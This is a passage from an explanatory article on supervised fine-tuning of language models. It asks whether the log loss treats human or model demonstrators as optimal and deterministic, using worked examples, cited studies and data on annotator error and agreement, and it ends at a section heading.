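# Treating human demonstrations as optimal and deterministic in fine-tuning

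## What is a model taught when it is fine-tuned on human demonstrations?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that already predicts text well, collect prompts paired with answers, and adjust the model until it gives those answers a high probability. Each prompt and its answer make up a demonstration, and the person or model that wrote the answer is the demonstrator. Early demonstrators were usually hired writers, but now they are more often other models.

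Fine-tuning on demonstrations trains a model to reproduce each demonstrated answer, so it may seem to treat the demonstrator as optimal (no better answer exists) and deterministic (the demonstrator would never have answered differently). Describing these assumptions precisely requires some terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward.

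### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor for each of its $n$ tokens:

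$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position $t$. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, the whole answer has probability 0.36.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies this reinforcement learning term to text. The policy is the model itself, the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Text is unusual because the number of possible actions is huge (32,000 for the LLaMA models that the paper cites) and because the new situation is always the old text plus the chosen token. All the randomness in an answer therefore comes from the policy. It is often convenient to treat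 the whole answer as a single action.

### The log loss

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, produces a base model. A base model is already a policy, but not a helpful one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, traces this to the training text, where one quiz question usually follows another. The model has learned to predict what text is likely to come next, which may not be an answer.

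SFT changes what tends to come next. For a set $D$ of demonstrations, it looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the log loss, also called cross-entropy loss. For each token the demonstrator used, it takes minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, then adds these values up over the answer and averages over the demonstrations. A token given probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.61, so the loss is largest when the model nearly ruled out what the demonstrator wrote. At each position the training target is one-hot, giving probability 1 to the demonstrator's token and 0 to every other token in the vocabulary.

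Pretraining uses the same loss. According to Lambert, fine-tuning differs mostly in its data and in a few settings. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions, and they update the parameters in much smaller steps.

The formula has no term for how good an answer is, so Chaudhari and colleagues call SFT a behaviourist approach. A developer who wants good summaries trains the model on examples of them and never has to define what makes a summary good. This helps because for many tasks (the paper mentions humour) nobody can write down the definition. But the choice of demonstrations is then the only judgement of quality.

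### Behaviour cloning

Training a policy by supervised learning to predict what a demonstrator did is called behaviour cloning, and it was used in robotics before it was applied to language models. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, present SFT as behaviour cloning on text, where prompts are the situations and answers are the labels to predict.

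The classic example of learning from human demonstrations is a neural network that learned to steer a van. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a small network that took in images of the road and produced a steering direction, but it had trained only on simulated roads. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau had a person drive the van for about five minutes while the network learned to match the driver's steering from the camera images. The network could then steer by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

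Even in this simple setting, Pomerleau did not use the driver's record unchanged. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, and so never demonstrates how to get back to it. Pomerleau therefore used software to make 14 copies of each camera image, each shifted sideways, and corrected the steering direction to match. Drivers also made momentary steering errors. The network trained on a set of 200 road scenes, and each new image and its copies replaced 15 old scenes. Ten of these were scenes the network already handled well, and the other five were chosen at random so that the driver's mistakes would not build up in the set.

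Pomerleau also used an unusual training target. The network had 30 output units, ranging from sharp left to sharp right, and he trained it on a bell-shaped spread of values around the driver's direction instead of the more obvious one-hot target. He suggested reading this spread as a probability distribution over the correct direction. He chose it because two nearly identical pictures of a road should produce nearly identical outputs, not to represent disagreement between drivers. The method also depends on steering directions being ordered, so that the neighbour of a correct direction is almost correct. Tokens have no such order, and the token next to "Paris" in a model's vocabulary list may be unrelated to it.

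### Where fine-tuning sits in training

The pattern that most later work builds on comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. They started from GPT-3, a base model, and hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The work then had three steps:

1. The contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.
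2. The contractors ranked several answers by the models to the same prompt, from best to worst. On rankings for 33,000 prompts the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that scores answers.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

A reward is a number that measures how good an answer is. Steps 2 and 3 together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

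In step 1, the researchers made 16 training passes through the demonstrations. The log loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, but further passes raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. Predicting the demonstrator's words is related to writing good answers, but the two goals are evidently different.

Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, write the objective of reinforcement learning next to that of SFT, which makes the difference plain. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward

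$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In the log loss, the answers come from the demonstrators. In this formula the model samples them itself, so training can favour an answer that no demonstrator ever wrote.

Since 2022, reward no longer has to come from a model of human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer or run the tests. Demonstrations have also shifted from human-written to model-generated, as Lambert shows through a series of published recipes. InstructGPT-style training used about 10,000 examples, mostly human-written. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them produced by other models such as GPT-4o. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, the developers took more than 100,000 worked solutions from an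 earlier version of their own system, filtered them heavily and fine-tuned on those before the main reinforcement learning run. Lambert concludes that synthetic data has "largely won" for SFT, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems.

Reports from late 2026 fit this picture, though the order of the stages varies. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes pretraining on 45 trillion tokens, followed by what it calls the standard paradigm of SFT, reinforcement learning, and a stage in which the model writes answers and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. The developers attribute nearly all their gains in these later stages to better synthetic tasks and data rather than new algorithms. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe with eight stages, begins with SFT and ends with RLHF. It says SFT is "not merely a warm-up" because it sets the floor for everything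 after it. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models, three had SFT after reinforcement learning, two had SFT without reinforcement learning, and the smallest had no SFT. The fine-tuning data came mainly from two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

Human demonstrations are still used as training data. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports on models that learn from them where to click on a screen. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised the smaller model's average score from 66.4 to 68.4 and the larger model's from 69.2 to 70.5, so most of the skill came from the demonstrations, at least on this task. When the demonstrator is a model, it still matters whether its answers are right and consistent. A model can be wrong, and since it normally draws its answers at random from a policy, it may well answer the same prompt differently the next time.

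### Ten writers and one prompt

In an invented example, ten writers answer the same prompt. Six write answer A, three write answer B, which is equally good, and one writes answer C, which is wrong. If each answer is treated as a single action, the writers as a group behave like a policy that gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. Zeng and colleagues call this "mixing", a term borrowed from the study of human choice. For a language model, it means giving different responses to the same prompt.

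Let A and B each earn a reward of 1, and C a reward of 0. The expected reward of the writers' policy is 0.9. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected reward possible, here 1, and any policy that never produces C achieves it. A deterministic policy always gives the same answer in the same situation; the opposite is a stochastic policy. Lambert has a homely example of a deterministic policy in a thermostat that switches the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F and off otherwise. He adds that this rule may not be optimal, depending on how the room warms and cools. The two properties come apart just as easily with answers:

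| Policy | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected reward | Optimal? | Deterministic? | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten writers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | no | no | 0.90 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| A or B by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | 0.69 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes | 0 |

The last column measures how random a policy is. The entropy of a set of shares $p_i$ is

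$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and for the ten writers it comes to 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A deterministic policy has entropy 0. The most that three answers allow is 1.10, when each has a third. Entropy takes no account of quality: if B were the wrong answer and C a good one, the figure would still be 0.90.

Users of a model rarely sample from exactly the probabilities that it learned. Most systems have a setting called temperature ($T$), which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

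$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Suppose a model has learned the writers' shares exactly, and someone samples from it at $T = 0.5$. The shares become proportional to their squares, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which after rescaling gives about 78 per cent for A, 20 per cent for B and 2 per cent for C. Entropy falls to 0.59 nats. As $T$ approaches 0, the model gives A every time, a practice known as greedy decoding. (Real systems apply the temperature token by token. The figures here hold exactly if the answers part ways at a single token and the model is certain of all the others.)

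The low temperature helps in this case because the wrong answer nearly vanishes and the expected reward rises from 0.9 to 0.98. But B also loses a third of its share, even though it is as good as A. Temperature changes an answer's probability based only on how common the answer is. If six of the ten writers had made the mistake, the same setting would have made it more frequent.

Whether the log loss really makes either of the suspected assumptions is a separate matter, but they can now be stated as two claims:

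- **Optimality:** the demonstrated answer earns the highest reward that any answer to the prompt could earn. Zeng and colleagues come close to this wording when they say that SFT views the response as a "golden answer".
- **Determinism:** the demonstrator has exactly one answer to each prompt and would give it every time.

The writer who chose C is a counterexample to the assumption that demonstrations are optimal. The three who chose B made no mistake, so their choice is evidence only against the assumption that demonstrations are deterministic.

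## Does the training loss assume a perfect demonstrator with only one answer?

Researchers who want to replace standard SFT often start by claiming that it assumes a perfect demonstrator or a single correct answer. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, write that SFT treats a single expert solution as the target, although many reasoning problems have several valid solutions. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduces behaviour cloning with the assumption that an optimal policy produced the data, so every recorded decision is optimal. But Sun also shows that SFT moves the model's probabilities as close as possible to the demonstrator's, whatever those are, and this derivation doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal. The two positions are compatible, because the dataset can introduce an assumption that the log loss doesn't contain.

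### The log loss with unlimited data

Suppose that an unlimited number of writers answer one prompt, in the same shares as the ten writers above: 0.6 for answer A, 0.3 for the equally good B and 0.1 for the wrong answer C. Write $p(y)$ for the share of writers who give answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ for the model's probability of it. The average log loss is

$$L = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log \pi(y)$$

Adding a little probability to answer $y$ lowers the loss at a rate of $p(y)/\pi(y)$. The model's probabilities must add up to 1, so it can raise one answer's probability only by lowering another's. If the ratio differs between two answers, moving probability to the answer with the higher ratio lowers the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the ratio is the same for every answer. Since $p$ and $\pi$ each add up to 1, that ratio must be 1, so the best model has $\pi(y) = p(y)$, which here means probabilities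 of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, writes the same fact as a sum:

$$L = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the writers' answers, which training cannot change. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers'. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. The lowest possible loss for the ten writers is therefore the entropy of their answers, 0.90 nats.

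| Model's shares of A, B and C | Average log loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.99 |

The second and third models almost never give the wrong answer, and both have a higher loss than the one that copies the writers' mistake. A model that never gave C would have an infinite loss, because one writer in ten wrote it. Sun calls this behaviour mass-covering, because the model has to give some probability to everything the demonstrator does. The derivation didn't depend on whether A, B or C was any good, or on whether the writers agreed, so the log loss by itself assumes neither optimality nor determinism.

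Some forms of behaviour cloning do assume a deterministic policy. Sun's general formula for behaviour cloning takes the squared distance between the demonstrator's action and the single action that the policy outputs. If half of all drivers steer 10 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 10 degrees right, the best policy under that formula drives straight into it. A language model does not have this problem because it outputs a probability for every token.

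A loss is "proper" if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The log loss is proper, but Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, point out that this guarantees little for a model that cannot represent the true probabilities. Their example is logistic regression, which can only fit an S-shaped curve. On data where the true probability is 0 on the left, 0.5 in the middle and 1 on the right, the curve with the lowest log loss was badly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities did not match how often the outcome occurred.

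Large language models seem flexible enough to come much closer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the most common answer's share of the samples as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, its most common answer is right 70 per cent of the time on questions where that share is 70 per cent. Base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Models that had gone through instruction tuning with reinforcement learning were not reliably calibrated either.

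These base models were trained only with the log loss, so the loss evidently does not push a model towards false certainty. However, the evidence comes from pretraining rather than SFT, and from questions with one right answer. It concerns a model's uncertainty about what is true, which is not quite the same as variety among good answers.

### One answer per prompt

An SFT dataset usually holds one answer to each prompt. The shares in the training data are then 1 for whatever the chosen writer wrote and 0 for everything else, instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy term is zero, and the loss for that prompt is just $-\log \pi(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the recorded answer. This loss can approach zero only if the model puts all its probability on $y^*$. With the ten writers, the model has a 60 per cent chance of learning to always give A, a 30 per cent chance of learning to always give B, and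 a 10 per cent chance of learning to always give the wrong answer.

Pretraining is different because short stretches of text recur. Thrampoulidis gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which different documents continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". He considers it essentially improbable that every context in such data would have just one continuation. Fine-tuning data usually comes close to having one continuation per context. Even if two writers answer the same prompt, their answers soon differ, and after that point each context (the prompt plus the answer so far) appears in only one of them.

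A model with finite weights can only approach a probability of 1, as Thrampoulidis notes, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities (the softmax) gives every token more than zero. Suppose a model starts by giving A, B and C a third each, the recorded answer is A, and training adjusts the three scores directly with a step size of 1. The probability of A is 0.58 after one step, 0.80 after three and 0.93 after ten. How deterministic the model becomes therefore depends heavily on how long training lasts.

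A model that fitted every prompt separately would keep some of the writers' variety, but across prompts instead of within each one. Over thousands of prompts like this one, it would still give A-type answers to 60 per cent and wrong answers to 10 per cent, for the same expected reward of 0.9. A user who repeated a question would get the same answer, so asking again would not correct a wrong one.

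### Equal credit for every token

The gradient (the direction in which training moves the model) makes it easier to see how SFT treats the quality of an answer. Let $z_a$ be the model's score, or logit, for token $a$, with $\pi(a) = \exp(z_a)/\sum_b \exp(z_b)$. If the demonstrator's token is $y$, the loss at that position is

$$-\log \pi(y) = -z_y + \log \sum_b \exp(z_b)$$

and its derivative with respect to each score is

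$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log \pi(y))}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a) - \mathbf{1}[a = y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a = y]$ is 1 for the demonstrator's token and 0 for any other. Training moves the scores the opposite way. It raises the demonstrated token by 1 minus its probability and lowers each rival by that rival's probability. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, draw the consequence that the least expected tokens get the largest corrections.

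Suppose that a single token decides between A, B and C, and that the model already has the writers' shares:

| Token demonstrated | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Average over the ten writers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer, C, gets the strongest push when it comes up because it is rare. Over all ten writers the pushes cancel, so, as before, a model that matches the demonstrators doesn't change. But if the only recorded writer is the one who chose C, the +0.9 push toward C remains.

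In reinforcement learning, the corresponding update is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t} A_t\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$A_t$ is the advantage of a token, or how much better it is than the current policy's average choice at the same position. Training makes a token more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. In *Distill Where You Fail*, Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compare the SFT update with this formula. The update has the same form, except that the demonstrator supplies the answers and the advantage is always 1. They conclude that SFT treats every teacher token as a "gold standard". *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) interprets SFT the same way.

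A model that gives the writers' mix of answers gets an average reward of 0.9. The true advantages are therefore +0.1 for A, +0.1 for B and −0.9 for C, but SFT uses +1 for all three. Many proposed improvements give some tokens more weight than others, but Li and colleagues show that a weight of zero or more can only strengthen or weaken the push towards a demonstrated token, not reverse it. Deleting bad examples from the dataset has the same effect as setting their weight to zero.

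"Gold standard" is a little too strong. A positive advantage means only that a token is better than the model's current average, which is a much weaker condition than being optimal. A base model that responds to a question with more questions has such a low average that almost any sincere human answer beats it. The condition is more likely to fail late in training, or when the model is already better at the task than the writer. The number 1 is also uninformative by itself. If a model sampled its own answers and gave each an advantage of 1, the updates would average out to zero. SFT changes the model because the answers come from someone else.

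A harsher reading comes from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They rewrite the update as if the model had sampled the answers itself:

$$-\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here the reward is 1 for an exact copy of the recorded answer and 0 for anything else, so B gets 0 if the writer happened to choose A. Dividing by $\pi(y \mid x)$ compensates for how rarely the model would sample the recorded answer. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.01, it would sample it once in a hundred tries on average, and the update is then multiplied by 100. Wu and colleagues blame this factor for SFT's weak performance on new problems. They cancelled it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average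 score on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.9 before training, 18.0 after ordinary SFT and 31.6 with the modified loss.

On this reading, SFT seems to assume both a perfect demonstrator and a single answer, but the single answer comes from the data. The derivation in *GFT* (2026) includes the step that Wu and colleagues pass over quickly. It first reaches a version with $p(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$ in place of the fraction above, which holds for any demonstrator and gives B its proper share. Only then does it replace $p$ with a distribution that puts all its weight on $y^*$, "for deterministic expert demonstrations". Wu and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning view as only a theoretical lens. Other researchers have derived SFT as a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective, or as a form of inverse Q-learning (which infers values from behaviour), so the formula hardly requires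 one interpretation.

Giving every demonstrated token equal credit is riskiest when the model finds the token unlikely. Li and colleagues distinguish two such cases. In the first, the model is unsure and the demonstrator may know something new. In the second, the model confidently prefers a sound alternative and the demonstrator may have made a mistake. SFT applies the same strong correction in both cases.

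Wrong demonstrations do not necessarily do damage. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, split a teacher model's long worked solutions into those with right and wrong final answers, and trained copies of the same model on each. After 16 passes through the data, the copy trained on wrong answers scored 40.0 per cent on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, against 37.3 for the other. On graduate-level science questions it scored 29.3 against 23.4. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may have been more instructive. A long solution with a wrong ending also contains many sound steps, and training makes the model more likely to produce those too, whereas a short answer such as C contains no such steps.

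### What the choice of decoding adds

Developers can make any trained model deterministic by using greedy decoding. In the example of the ten writers, greedy decoding improves on their answers only because most of them were right. Someone who relies on it for quality assumes that the most common choice is good and that users need only one answer.

Greedy decoding also picks one token at a time, so it can produce an answer that few people gave. Suppose four out of ten writers answer "Paris" and the other six split evenly among three sentences that begin with "The". Greedy decoding starts with "The", because six writers did, and produces a sentence that only two wrote.

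Much current research does not decode this way. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, and the evaluations in *GFT* used 0.5. At temperature 1, a model that has kept the demonstrators' variety will produce varied answers. Even then, a developer who releases the fine-tuned model without further training for quality relies on the demonstrators being good. Imitation is the best possible policy only if the demonstrators are optimal, and a perfect copy of the ten writers scores 0.9.

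### Shared parameters and early stopping

The one-hot argument assumes a model that fits each prompt separately. Real models use the same parameters for all prompts, and defenders of SFT can reply that this undoes much of the harm. Suppose 1,000 differently worded prompts ask for the same thing, and each has one answer by one writer, with 600 As, 300 Bs and 100 Cs in total. A model that treats the prompts alike must give them all the same probabilities, and by the same derivation as before, the best ones are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pooling the prompts therefore gives the same result as unlimited data. The model also learns mistakes in proportion to how often writers make them, so pooling addresses the objection that SFT treats demonstrations as deterministic, but not the objection that it treats them as optimal.

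Some evidence of pooling comes from image recognition, where each training picture has only one label. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to sort pictures into animals and objects, after relabelling 30 per cent of the cats as objects. They trained it until it matched every training label, including the false ones. On new pictures, the network reproduced the mix of labels, classifying roughly 30 per cent of the cats as objects. Its results for other animals were largely unaffected, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats.

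Nakkiran and Bansal looked only at the network's top choice for each picture, so the labels varied between pictures, but any one picture of a cat always got the same label. They prove a version of the result for a method that copies the label of the most similar training example, and they suspect that something similar happens in networks. The analogous outcome for a language model would be a weaker kind of pooling than the reply requires, because the model would give a fixed answer to each new prompt and the demonstrators' mix would appear only across many prompts.

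Another possible mechanism could either help or hinder pooling. According to *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), contexts with similar sets of next words acquire increasingly similar internal representations during training. In pretraining, where a context can have many continuations, this should help the model apply what it learns from one context to related ones. With one answer per prompt, the same tendency might draw the prompts answered with A together and away from those answered with B.

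The other part of the reply is that training stops early. Błasiok and colleagues point out that older image classifiers fitted small datasets exactly and were poorly calibrated, whereas models trained on massive datasets have little chance to memorise, so lowering the loss on the training data also lowers it on new data. Fine-tuning falls somewhere in between. Kopiczko and colleagues report that Olmo 3 made two passes over more than two million examples, DeepSeek-R1 made two or three passes, and LIMO made 15 over a small curated set. InstructGPT's 16 passes are at the upper end.

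Kopiczko and colleagues also measured how quickly memorisation sets in. They trained Olmo3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, for a fixed 51,200 updates, either on many examples once each or on fewer examples repeatedly. They used other models' worked solutions as the examples and tested on two years of AIME and the science questions.

| Passes | Examples | Training tokens predicted correctly (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Solved in at least one attempt (%) |
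|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7 | 17.2 | 40.1 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1 | 27.6 | 54.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0 | 38.5 | 68.5 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 73.7 |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 71.5 |

After one pass, the model's top choice still differed from the demonstrator's for about a quarter of the training tokens. After 32 passes it never did. On held-out solutions the log loss rose and the entropy of the predictions fell, just as the one-hot argument predicts. Yet accuracy on the tests more than doubled, so developers of reasoning models have a good reason to train for longer than the reply allows. (Part of the gain was that the model learned to finish. It completed 24 per cent of its answers after one pass and 89 per cent after 32.)

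The last two columns count against the strongest form of the charge. A deterministic model would either solve a problem in every attempt or fail in every attempt, so the two figures would be equal. After 32 passes they were 38.8 and 73.7. Memorising one answer to each training prompt had made the model deterministic, or nearly so, on those prompts. It also became more confident on new problems, but its answers to them still varied.

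The reply is therefore strongest when a dataset has many related prompts answered by different people and training makes only a few passes over them. It fails for prompts unlike any others in the dataset, and for small datasets with many passes. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also criticise the log loss for favouring the few recorded responses in a small dataset over other plausible ones, and they found in tests that variety narrows after SFT. Pooling also fails if the model can tell from a prompt's wording which writer answered it, because it can then learn each writer's habits separately. Nor can pooling restore variety that was never in the data, as when every writer follows the same house style.

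Whether SFT assumes a perfect demonstrator with only one answer thus depends on whether the claim is about the loss, the data or the way people use the model:

| Claim | Optimality | Determinism |
|---|---|---|
| The log loss assumes it | No. The loss is lowest when the model makes the demonstrators' mistakes as often as they do. | No. The loss is lowest at the demonstrators' own mix of answers. |
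| The data format imposes it | In part. Every recorded answer gets the same positive credit, and nothing marks one as worse than another. | Yes, with one answer per prompt and a model that fits each prompt separately. Pooling and early stopping weaken the effect. |
| The use of the model presupposes it | Yes, if the developer treats a faithful copy as the best possible model. Greedy decoding needs only the commonest choice to be good. | Yes under greedy decoding. No when users sample at temperature 1. |

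## How often do human demonstrators err, and how often do they merely differ?

The harm from giving every recorded answer the same credit depends on how many are mistakes and how many merely differ from what other people would have written. The ten writers above were invented, so we can't use them to estimate either number.

Figures for written answers are scarce, because researchers have seldom asked several people to answer the same prompt and then checked the results. They have much more often asked several people, usually called annotators, to label the same text or to say which of two answers is better. A label is a very short demonstration if a model learns to reproduce it. But choosing among three options leaves less room for error and variety than writing a page does, so figures for labels are only a rough guide to written answers.

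### Labels with a known answer

The most direct measure of error is how often an annotator's labels match the gold labels, which are the ones that a dataset's makers treat as correct. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, give the range for three datasets that record which worker supplied which label:

| Dataset | Question put to the workers | Workers | Lowest match with gold | Highest match |
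|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Is this comment on a Wikipedia talk page a personal attack? | 4,048 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| WikiToxicity | Is this comment toxic, neutral or healthy? | 4,301 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Sentence Polarity | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 203 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

We can infer little about the typical worker from these extremes. Among 4,000 people, somebody will do very badly, especially if some labelled only a few comments. A high score can also mislead. If nine comments in ten are harmless, a worker who always answers "not an attack" matches the gold label 90 per cent of the time without reading anything.

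The lowest scores in the range are more informative. Someone guessing between two labels should be right about half the time, and would almost never get only 20 of 100 sentences right. A worker who scores 0.20 over many sentences has therefore probably misread the instructions or swapped the labels, and reversing every answer would raise the score to 0.80. A method that assumes errors are random will handle this systematic mistake badly.

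Ghiasvand and colleagues also used a fourth dataset, GoEmotions, as a control. Its 82 trained raters, who assigned emotions to Reddit comments, were all of similar quality. Some of the spread in the table therefore seems to come from hiring large anonymous crowds. Contractors who pass a screening test, like OpenAI's 40, probably differ less in skill.

Careful checking does not remove all errors. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), experts read 100 papers submitted to the datasets track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and recorded facts about each, such as whether people or models had produced its annotations. A second expert then reviewed and corrected the records. When the researchers rechecked 100 data points with the help of a language model's outputs, 26 per cent were still wrong. In many of these, the expert had recorded human annotations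 as model-generated.

That figure is not a general error rate for checked data. With only 100 data points, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 35 per cent. The task also required people to find small details in long papers, and the language model often made the same kind of mistake as the experts. But a second reader evidently can miss a good deal, so quality-assured data can still contain errors.

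Models now do much of this labelling themselves. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, had models mark the exact words in a text that contained a factual error, a translation error or a propaganda technique. They also hired crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task to mark factual errors in 1,200 texts. The models agreed only moderately with the human annotators but made errors about as often as the skilled crowdworkers, so two annotators can evidently be equally good and still mark different things.

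### What an agreement rate can and cannot show

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers usually report how often annotators agree with one another. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced the training data agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, who produced none of the data and did not take the screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, the researchers themselves agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. All these figures measure agreement on comparisons between answers, not on the demonstrations that the contractors wrote.

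Ouyang and colleagues call this agreement quite high. It is hard to say what it implies about error, though, because very different situations produce the same number. Suppose first that every comparison has a right answer, and that each labeller finds it with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

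For this to equal 0.726, $a$ must be about 0.84, which means that each labeller is wrong in 16 per cent of comparisons.

Now suppose instead that nobody ever makes a mistake, but that a share $d$ of the comparisons are matters of taste on which people split evenly. Two labellers agree on all the other comparisons and on half of these, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = 1 - \frac{d}{2}$$

This equals 0.726 when $d$ is 0.55. The same agreement rate could therefore come from 16 per cent error with no differences of taste, from differences of taste on more than half of the comparisons with no error, or from many mixtures of the two.

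Agreement also depends on how much there is to disagree about. Many researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If labellers choose between two answers and pick each equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 72.6 per cent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.45.

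*Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat model, shows that agreement depends on the question raters are asked. Three raters judged whether each answer broke safety rules, and a similar chance-corrected measure of their agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the batch. Agreement was lower in batches where the models broke the rules often. Raters seem to have found it easier to agree that a harmless answer was harmless than to agree about the rest.

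### Why people disagree

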